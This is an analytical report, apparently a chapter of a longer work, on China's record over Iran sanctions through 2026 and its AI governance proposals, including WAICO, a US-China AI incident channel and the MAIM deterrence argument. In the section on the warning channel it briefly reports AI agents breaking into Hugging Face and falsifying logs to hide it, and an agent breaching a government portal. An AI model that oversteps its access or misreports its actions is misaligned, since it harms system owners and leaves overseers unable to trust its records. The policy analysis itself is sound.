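China had several reasons to support sanctions in 2010. Iran had admitted the previous September to a second hidden enrichment plant, near Qom. Russia now supported sanctions, and China had not cast a veto alone since 1999. American and Israeli officials warned China that without sanctions there might be a war, which would raise the price of oil, and Saudi Arabia was ready to sell China more oil. The simplest reason, which applies to all four of China's votes, is that the sanctions cost it very little. Its trade with Iran grew from about $14 billion in 2006 to about $45 billion in 2011.

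American law put more pressure on China than the UN did. From 2012 Washington threatened to cut off foreign banks from the American financial system if they paid Iran's central bank for oil, but it exempted countries that reduced their purchases. China's imports of Iranian oil fell by about a fifth that year, to some 440,000 barrels a day, and Washington renewed China's exemption every six months. It also penalised the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese lender, by cutting off its access to dollars. Kunlun went on handling Iranian payments because it had no more access to lose.

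### The 2015 deal and the reactor at Arak

In July 2015 Iran signed a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it for fifteen years, and to give inspectors far more access than before. In return, the UN, the EU and the United States lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231.

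China's job was to help redesign a reactor that Iran was building at Arak. As originally designed, it would have run on natural uranium and produced enough plutonium for one or two nuclear weapons a year. Under the deal, Iran took out the reactor's core and filled it with concrete. China and the United States led a working group on a replacement with half the power and slightly enriched fuel, which would make too little plutonium in a year for a bomb. Chinese and Iranian companies signed the first design contract in April 2017.

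This was useful work on a real danger, but Iran wanted the reactor and was paying for the design, so China risked no retaliation. China also stood to gain from the end of sanctions. Xi Jinping visited Tehran within a week of sanctions being lifted in January 2016, and the two governments talked of raising trade to $600 billion over ten years, though it never came close to that. Britain took America's place in the working group after 2018, and in 2020 Washington withdrew the waivers that had shielded foreign companies working at Arak. Israel bombed the unfinished reactor in June 2025.

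### Buying the oil

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. He restored American sanctions and, in May 2019, ended all exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil. Japan, South Korea and India stopped buying. Iran began to break the deal's limits that July, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

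China's purchases of Iranian oil fell at first and then recovered. EPRINC's *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes* (2026), from an American energy research group, puts China's share of Iran's oil exports at 30–50% before 2018 and 75–95% in 2023–25. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, estimates that Iran's exports to China grew by almost 870,000 barrels a day between 2020 and 2023. (Its text says 870 million, which must be a slip.) FDD (2024), a Washington think-tank that wants tougher sanctions, used EIA data to show that Iran sold $16 billion of petroleum in 2020 and $144 billion over the next three years. In 2025 China took about 1.4 million barrels a day, roughly 90% of Iran's oil exports and 14% of China's own imports, according to Arab News' *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?*.

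The trade in Iranian oil works by keeping large Chinese companies out of it. Iranian tankers sail to waters off Malaysia and transfer their cargo to other ships, which deliver it to small private refineries, known as teapots, mostly in Shandong province. Big state oil companies need dollars and foreign partners, so sanctions would hurt them much more than a teapot that depends on cheap sanctioned crude. Some teapots are still vulnerable because they have dealt in dollars and bought American technology, according to OFAC's *Sanctions Risk of Dealing with Teapot Oil Refineries* (2026), an alert from the US Treasury's sanctions office. An American government report on the trade covers 154 tankers and 19 ports, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian oil continued reaching customers despite sanctions, EIA data shows*.

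At the 2025 volume, every $5 of discount per barrel saved Chinese buyers about $2.6 billion a year. The purchases mattered far more to Iran. At $60 a barrel they would have brought in around $30 billion. Without that money, Tehran would have found it much harder to resist American demands.

Washington also let some of this happen. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Petroleum Exports to China and U.S. Sanctions* lists real enforcement in 2023–24, including penalties on 23 vessels and the seizure of nearly a million barrels from one tanker, which was less than Iran sold to China in a day. FDD suspects the Biden administration feared that full enforcement would raise oil prices, which seems plausible.

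The second Trump administration sanctioned five of China's small independent refineries, known as teapots. On 2 May 2026, according to Global Trade Alert's *Treasury issues alert on sanctions risks linked to China-based teapot refineries* (2026), Beijing issued a blocking order telling firms in China not to comply with these sanctions. China had previously let small firms evade American sanctions, but now it was openly resisting them.

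US naval blockades stopped China's imports of Iranian oil, which sanctions had failed to do. During the war that began in February 2026, the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports twice, and loadings at Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, fell from 1.8 million barrels a day in March to 260,000 in May, according to the Greek news site Dnews. Oil already at sea kept China supplied for months, but its imports from Iran then fell from 980,000 barrels a day in August to 475,000 in September, and arrivals stopped on 26 September. The teapots, China's small independent refiners, turned to Iraqi oil, which Business Standard's *China refiners turn to Iraqi oil* describes as among the cheapest comparable crude they could still get.

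### Snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 deal had to solve a problem with the veto. If Iran cheated, Russia or China could block new UN sanctions. But Iran would not accept a deal that left the old ones in place. The answer was a procedure called snapback, which works as follows:

1. Any state taking part in the deal tells the Security Council that another participant is seriously failing to carry it out.
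2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that continues the relief from sanctions.
3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return automatically.

In 2015 China agreed to give up its veto over restoring the UN sanctions on Iran. Any vote would be on keeping the sanctions relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. The agreement was a real concession on enforcement, though it applied only to penalties that China had already helped to weaken.

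Washington tried to use the procedure in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, opposed the attempt, mostly because the United States had left the deal two years earlier. Britain, France and Germany had not left, and they started the procedure on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium and its refusal to cooperate with inspectors. On 19 September only four members, China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria, voted to continue the sanctions relief. A Chinese and Russian proposal to extend it by six months also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

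China refused to recognise the UN sanctions on Iran that Britain, France and Germany restored in 2025. It argues that the three countries had themselves broken the 2015 nuclear deal by joining in American sanctions, and that they had not exhausted the deal's procedure for settling disputes. It also says that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, and that this ended the Security Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme.

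The argument about expiry adds nothing to the other two, because the resolution does not expire in this way if the old sanctions have already come back. The dispute therefore depends on whether the snapback was valid. The text favours the Europeans. It requires a notification from a participant, which they gave, and does not make good conduct a condition. They had also opened the dispute procedure in January 2020. China's argument about fairness is stronger, because Iran kept its side of the deal for a year after Washington left and got almost none of the trade that the Europeans had promised.

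### Blocking the monitors

In 2026, China and Russia tried to keep Iran's nuclear programme off the UN Security Council's agenda. In July they objected to a meeting on it, arguing that Resolution 2231 had expired. Iran's state-run Press TV reported the objection approvingly in *Russia, China reject Western push to use UNSC against Iran* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan called the objection a veto, but vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. Al Bayan also quotes what Bahrain's delegate told the session, so the meeting evidently went ahead.

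On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 in favour and 3 against, with 8 abstentions, according to the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. China, which had voted for the referral in 2006, voted against this one with Russia and Niger. Before the vote, Beijing and Moscow had joined Iran in writing that the agency "lacks a legal basis" even to report on Iran's activities, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. That claim goes well beyond a complaint about snapback, because the agency's right to inspect Iran's nuclear material comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which Iran still belongs, and long predates the 2015 deal.

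Eight days later the United States asked the Council to extend by a year the mandate of its expert panel on the Iran sanctions. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports 11 votes for, vetoes by China and Russia, and abstentions by Pakistan and Somalia. China had voted to create the panel in 2010. It had only abstained when Russia ended the similar panel on North Korea in 2024.

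The veto changed little in practice, because the revived panel had never had any members. The UN Secretary-General had proposed some, but the Council never approved them. The sanctions remain in force for governments that recognise them, and France said it would look into ways to enforce them. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one for North Korea.

A 2022 rule requires the General Assembly to meet after every veto, and China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, explained his country's veto there on 1 October. According to China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026), he called the snapback "flawed both legally and procedurally" and blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal, the "maximum pressure" campaign and the use of force during negotiations. He also said that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons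 and that China had "no selfish interests" in the matter.

China and Russia lost another vote on 27 October, when the Council decided to meet on the nuclear question. At the meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged the United States to pledge not to attack Iran again, as China Daily's *China calls for balanced approach to Iran nuclear issue* (2026) reports. In December Iran was still arguing that resolution 2231 had expired, in a letter objecting to a new UN report, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

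### Principle or customer?

Beijing is right that Washington broke the deal first. Inspectors reported that Iran was within its limits when the United States withdrew in May 2018. China can also present its purchases of Iranian oil as upholding the deal, since the right to sell oil was a large part of what Iran received for accepting the limits. But China kept increasing its purchases after Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, and there is no sign that it made them conditional on Iran returning to the limits.

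Beijing's other main argument is that attacking a state whose nuclear sites are under inspection damages the treaty that provides for the inspections. There is strong evidence for this. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's sites in June 2025, the agency could report that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and nobody outside the country can say how much of the uranium survives. Other governments may also notice that North Korea left the treaty, built bombs and has not been attacked.

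But the argument doesn't excuse Iran. The day before the bombing, the agency had found Iran in breach of its obligations over uranium traces at sites it had never declared. Iran had also removed the agency's cameras in 2022. China's vote against a resolution demanding the return of inspections also seems inconsistent with concern about losing them.

China's critics say it is protecting a customer and itself. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, told the Council that the vetoes were meant "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities". UN sanctions cover missile supplies but not purchases of Iranian oil, which break American sanctions, so the charge is not mainly about oil. CNN reported in October 2025 that ships had carried about 2,000 tonnes of sodium perchlorate, an ingredient of missile fuel, from China to Iran since the snapback. A functioning panel would probably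 have asked Beijing about such cargoes.

China was buying 1.4 million barrels of discounted Iranian oil a day, so it very likely had a selfish interest in how the world treated Iran. But its position was the same in October, after the oil stopped arriving on 26 September 2026. Beijing may have been thinking of the trade it hopes to resume, but more likely it also had a reason that doesn't depend on oil. Accepting the restored sanctions would have put UN authority behind Washington's side in a war that China considers illegal. China had the same fear when it vetoed the draft resolution on Hormuz in April.

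### Iran beside North Korea

China had great economic influence over both governments, yet it squeezed North Korea hard in 2017 and never did the same to Iran.

| | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| China's exposure | High: shared border, refugees, American troops, a possible Japanese bomb | Lower: distant, but a war threatens oil supplies |
| China's leverage | About 98% of official trade, plus crude by pipeline | About 90% of oil exports until the blockade |
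| UN mandate | Bans on most exports, caps on oil | Never covered oil sales, and China says it has lapsed |
| Pressure on China | Threats to its banks and of war next door, hopes of a trade deal | Bank threats in 2012, later penalties on small refineries |
| Outcome | Purchases fell 88% in 2018, then enforcement slackened. The North kept its bombs | Purchases fell by a fifth in 2012, then reached record levels. Iran's uranium is unaccounted for |

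The clearest difference between China's treatment of North Korea and Iran seems to be the UN mandate, but that mandate partly reflects how far China was already willing to go. China carried out much of what the Security Council ordered against North Korea, and could say that the Council had ordered nothing on Iranian oil. But China helped write both mandates, accepting a ban on North Korean coal and keeping oil out of the Iranian texts.

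China's exposure to the danger probably explains more. A North Korean test shakes towns inside China, while an Iranian bomb would first alarm Israel and the Gulf states. China would still lose from an Iranian bomb, because Saudi Arabia might want one too and another war could follow, but the harm to China would be indirect and other states would suffer most of the damage.

Pressure on China also worked differently in the two cases. In 2012 and 2017 the United States threatened banks that needed dollars, and China's trade fell. After 2019 most of the Iranian trade moved to refineries and lenders with little business in America, so each new penalty hit a firm that could be replaced. The United States could have penalised larger Chinese banks but did not in either case, presumably because that would also have hurt the American economy.

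China may have less leverage over Iran than its share of Iranian oil purchases suggests. Andrew Latham, an American political scientist, argues in *China’s Strait of Hormuz Strategy Has Nothing to Do With Aircraft Carriers* (19FortyFive, 2026) that even a quiet hint of smaller purchases would influence Tehran, because no other country buys nearly as much Iranian oil. But he says outsiders can't tell whether Beijing has ever made such a hint. Beijing did not protest publicly even when Iranian forces seized a Chinese-owned tanker, the *Advantage Sweet*, in April 2023.

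The American blockade has since roughly tested what would happen if China stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports to China fell to zero in late September 2026, a larger cut than Beijing would ever have made by itself. In early December, Tehran was still refusing to change its terms for reopening the strait or to let inspectors into the bombed sites. A peacetime warning from China, as a friend, might have worked better than a blockade by an enemy, particularly before 2025, when Iran had more to lose. But China might have given up the oil, and with it its influence in Tehran, without getting the inspectors back.

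## What has China offered on international AI safety, and where does it stop?

China mostly responded to drafts by Western governments on Iran and North Korea, but on AI it has written its own proposals. Since October 2023 Beijing has published a set of principles and an action plan, founded an intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai, and agreed with Washington on a channel for warnings. Most of this, like Chinese peacekeeping, is for governments that want it. Nothing Beijing has announced would let China, or anyone else, make an unwilling government stop an AI project.

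### What the texts contain

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. It is a short list of principles and is still Chinese policy, since China (2025) submitted it to a UN commission on science and technology. In its opening lines, Beijing warns of risks that are hard to foresee, says AI governance affects the fate of all humanity, and asks governments to give development and security equal weight.

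*China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), released by the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, opens by calling AI an "international public good that benefits mankind". Most of its thirteen points concern infrastructure, data, standards, energy use and help for poorer countries. The point on safety asks governments to assess risks, manage AI systems according to how dangerous they are, and share information about threats.

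The agreement that created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) followed in July 2026. The table compares the three texts. The entries for the agreement come from Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) and from *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice by RCC, a post-Soviet grouping of communications authorities.

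| | Initiative, 2023 | Action plan, 2025 | WAICO agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Suppliers of AI should "respect other countries' national sovereignty" | Respect for sovereignty is a guiding principle | Upholds "the purposes of the UN Charter" |
| Loss of control | AI should always remain "under human control" | AI should be safe and controllable | AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" |
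| Open models | Technology should be available on "open-source terms" | Backs international open-source communities | Supports an open-source ecosystem |
| Technology restrictions | Opposes "unilateral coercive measures" | Asks states to lower technical barriers | None announced |

The 2023 text takes the strongest position against technology restrictions. Its drafters almost certainly had American chip controls in mind, but the wording is much broader. Cutting off chips or cloud computing is the mildest way to slow another state's AI project against its will, and a government cut off by a few other states could cite the Chinese text in its defence. China's own controls on rare earths and other minerals, some of which it still applies, are hard to reconcile with the same clause.

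The sovereignty clauses also weigh against stopping another state's AI project. Under them, training a model in a domestic data centre looks like an internal affair, at least until the model does harm abroad. Beijing accepted that North Korea's nuclear weapons were a matter for the Security Council. It could argue the same about an AI system nobody can control, on the grounds that it threatens every country, but none of the three texts makes that argument.

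The 2023 initiative makes the organisations that develop AI responsible for keeping it under human control. It names nobody to check whether they succeed, and the action plan leaves assessment to governments and industry.

### The organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Wang Yi signed for China, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The signatories include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

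Eight more governments (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China was the first to ratify, and the total has since reached 38, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia's prime minister signed his government's acceptance in November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

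Any state may join WAICO, but no Western or strongly Western-aligned country has, and India's World expects none to. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) describes the first signatories as countries of the Global South, though Russia and Serbia don't fit that description well. China is probably the only member whose companies build models close to the frontier, so WAICO could at most help China restrain itself or states that are not yet near the frontier. Iran and Sudan, which have been under UN sanctions, would presumably resist giving it any power to punish.

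The announced functions of the World AI Cooperation Organization are modest. RCC lists harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another, and supporting open-source software. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) adds exchanges of experience and technology, help aligning national strategies, joint research and teaching, and projects to bring AI into industry and medicine.

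Xinhua's report mentions no budget, no formula for members' contributions, no right to inspect anything and no penalty for members that violate the agreement. The report is short and may omit clauses, so only the agreement itself could settle whether it includes any of these. But a power to inspect laboratories or punish members would have been the most newsworthy part of the treaty, and neither Beijing nor Moscow has mentioned one. China provides the headquarters, and its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China would run the organisation's work in the meantime, so it probably pays most of the early costs, though it has not announced how much.

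*Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, calls WAICO "a public good for improving global AI governance". Some of WAICO's output would meet the strict definition of a public good, such as a technical standard that anyone can read and use, but training courses mostly benefit the officials who attend them. In a separate 2024 plan, China promised ten such courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

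China also benefits from setting up WAICO. The international law professor Magliveras (2026) writes that becoming the world's norm-setter on AI would be "no small feat". Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment told India's World that Washington was retreating from international talks on AI norms, and that Beijing hoped to win the Global South's backing for a "state-centric" approach to technology. In the payment rule, the side gain (S) is therefore large, while the cost (C) is small and retaliation (R) is close to zero. A state would set up WAICO on those terms even if it cared little about AI accidents.

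A Chinese research institute, quoted in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, describes two paths for the world, WAICO and an American path of export controls and exclusive groups. If Beijing accepts that contrast, it would be hard for WAICO to adopt its own export controls, even against a reckless state.

### A channel for warnings

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and issued no joint statement. Trump and Xi revived the idea at their summit in Washington in September 2026. On 25 September, the White House announced that the two governments would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"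 dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's foreign ministry calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, however, said at the White House that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

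A warning about an AI incident is useful only if the company reports the incident to its government, the government judges it serious enough to pass on, the warning reaches the right people in the other capital, and those people know what to do about it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require big AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and would then have to agree on a threshold. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, but those rules are poorly suited to a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory.

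Specialists disagree about what should count. Triolo suggested one trigger could be an AI agent that gets into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should learn quickly of an incident involving nuclear command systems.

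In one recent case, according to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Both cases involved American models, so China might at first receive more warnings than it sends. Chinese laboratories may have had undisclosed incidents of their own.

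Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American plan to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the governments also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". China's public summary did not list either subject. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should follow an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's worry, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

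The November round may not have taken place. On 17 November it still had no date, although several specialists expected it around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen two days later. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session since, or any result from one. Both leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and officials may have held talks there without announcing them. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, had warned that September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

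A working channel would help both countries, and everyone else if it stopped an accident from spreading. It is also the easiest kind of contribution for Beijing, because the only other government it would affect has asked for it and a warning leaves each side to deal with its own companies.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In Xinhua's broader and vaguer account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

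The military agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That makes it weaker than the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, when both governments put in writing that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more kinds of military action, but it rests on one American official's account. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody had defined which decisions humans must make. Neither leader has publicly defined those decisions.

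The same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, The Daily Jagran (2026) reported. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Xi urged governments at the summit to keep technology development open. Trump's position matters for judging China because a binding agreement on frontier AI needs Washington too, and in the autumn of 2026 he was more openly against one than Xi was.

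Vladimir Putin joined the two later that day for an unprecedented three-way meeting, which seems to have produced nothing on AI. AP had expected the three to discuss nuclear arms, Ukraine and the Middle East, and their joint declaration promised a "dialogue" on nuclear risks.

### What Beijing asks of its own companies

China could make its warnings more credible by restraining its own developers, and in some respects it is stricter than the United States. Since August 2023, national rules have covered generative AI services offered to the Chinese public. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launching a service that could influence public opinion. The tests deal largely with what a chatbot says, including whether it contradicts the Communist Party. The rules do not apply to models that a laboratory trains and keeps in-house, although a dangerous system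 would first appear inside a laboratory.

Official Chinese guidance takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously. In September 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI safety framework that describes a future in which AI acquires resources by itself, copies itself and tries to take power from humans. A revised version a year later made preventing a loss of control one of its principles. But the framework is advisory, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

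In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments drawn up by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, set up safety teams and publish more about risks. Outsiders have few ways to check whether they have done so.

Several leading Chinese researchers and institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its emergence a "pivotal moment" for Chinese governance of frontier AI, but note substantial challenges at home. The association gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart, but it is a network, not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to withhold a model.

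China's most valuable contribution for most users is probably its open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and publishing them lets anyone run the model on their own computers. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of some of the world's strongest open models. These models are much closer to a public good than WAICO is, because anyone can download them. The developers paid for the training, although the models also bring them customers and influence.

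At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi urged other countries to seize the opportunities of open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". Later, at a summit of the BRICS group of large emerging economies in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform. Beijing's case is a good one for users who cannot afford an American subscription, such as a clinic in Togo.

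But publishing weights also gives up control. A company can shut off an online service when it discovers a danger, or refuse to serve a customer it distrusts, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Anyone with enough computing power can also retrain the model, and can often remove its safeguards cheaply. If a third state set out to build a dangerous system, Chinese open models could give it a better starting point than it would have had alone. Today's models may well be safe enough for this not to matter much, and American companies have published weights too. Still, the more capable the models China gives away, the harder it becomes for Beijing or anyone else to stop a particular government from using them.

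The *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, describes "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures" that China and the United States had aimed at frontier models by July 2026, while American laboratories stressed the dangers of China's rise in AI. A Chinese official could therefore easily read an American proposal to slow AI for safety's sake as an attempt to keep China behind.

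### Chinese voices on pausing

Chinese officials have talked for several years about the need for brakes on AI. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that humans must be able to press a pause button at critical moments. In the same speech he accused some developed countries of blocking others' technological progress in pursuit of hegemony. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Both were talking about keeping one's own AI systems under control, and Ding's comparison assumes that AI development continues.

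Some Chinese scientists go much further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. A year later Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, met Western scientists in Beijing and agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

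These signatories are prominent, and Yao has advised on national policy, so Beijing knows their views well, but their signatures do not commit the government. The 2025 statement is also only about a sentence long and does not specify who would enforce a ban against a country that ignored it. No Chinese official appears to have answered that question in public or proposed penalties for a state that refuses to stop.

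China's firmest duty to help penalise a state for its AI project comes from its general obligations under the UN Charter. If the Security Council found under Chapter VII that the project threatened international peace and ordered sanctions, China would have to carry them out, as it had to with the ban on North Korean coal exports. The Council has never made such a finding about AI, and China could veto one.

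## Would China act alone to stop another state's AI project?

When the Security Council is deadlocked, a government that wants to stop a foreign AI project has to act without it. China has condemned other states for acting without the Council, most recently over the bombing of Iran. But according to a widely discussed American argument, China would do the same against the United States.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

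*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals will sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

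MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack. If every state expects this, none should think it worth trying to gain dominance through AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to act because waiting would be worse. A laboratory that hands its research over to AI systems might improve them so quickly that rivals could not close a lead of a few months. The winner could then design weapons that defeat other countries' nuclear forces, and China could put little trust in a promise to leave it alone. The leader might also lose control of its own system, which would threaten its rivals just as badly. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same case, arguing that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin "would not stand idly by" if an American monopoly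 on power were close.

*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) uses Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as an example of technologists' hype about how AI will affect deterrence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think-tank, is more sympathetic. Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own rough probability for each.

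| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China will sabotage American AI and delay it by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities give about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that sabotage and the threat of it slow AI by at least six months. But the second claim already includes the six-month delay. On his numbers, the delay therefore has a probability of about 42%, which is the chance that the first two claims, both about China, are true. The 25% is the chance that Washington also gives in. The chance that China at least tries must be higher than 42%, since the second claim also requires the sabotage to work. These are one researcher's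 guesses, mainly useful for showing where people disagree.

### Would China expect to lose everything?

Delaney counts China as having lost nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. He thinks the size of the gap between Chinese and American AI matters more than which country is first. Beijing has little to fear from coming second if Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI.

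Some Chinese writing supports the claim that Beijing would be afraid. An article from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think-tank, reports that Chinese experts worry about AI helping an enemy find and destroy China's nuclear weapons. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), two scholars in Shanghai, expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence and want China to prepare. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) took the opposite view, that AI would strengthen great powers' conventional forces without affecting nuclear stability.

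These scholars mostly discuss AI in weapons and intelligence systems. A general can worry about an enemy using AI to better track his missile launchers and never consider that one country might own a superintelligence.

Beijing also has reasons to think it won't fall so far behind. Chris McGuire, the former American official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, goes further and says he believes America's "AI bubble" will burst. A leader who agreed with him would have no reason to interrupt American AI projects. Delaney adds that even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every Chinese warhead, and a government with a few dozen left could still retaliate.

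*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that Chinese analysts must be as alert to the stakes as American ones, and that spies and military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres. The paper is probably right about preparation, which is routine for such agencies. But Xi would decide whether to launch the attacks, and he would have to be convinced that the danger was real. Delaney's 70% estimate looks high for China today, though one frightening demonstration of American AI could make it look low.

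### Could Beijing tell in time?

China would also have to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), thinks this is the weakest part of MAIM. Foreign spies can count chips and data centres, but they can't see a better algorithm in a satellite photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost far less than its American rivals. A breakthrough could also come faster than an intelligence service can report it, and the work is spread across many laboratories and sites that would all need watching. Spying can also cause a crisis, because a state may not be able to tell whether a foreign agent is checking its progress or stealing its work.

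A state might mistakenly attack a rival that is buying many chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss a real breakthrough and lose everything. Fear of missing a breakthrough makes a mistaken attack more likely.

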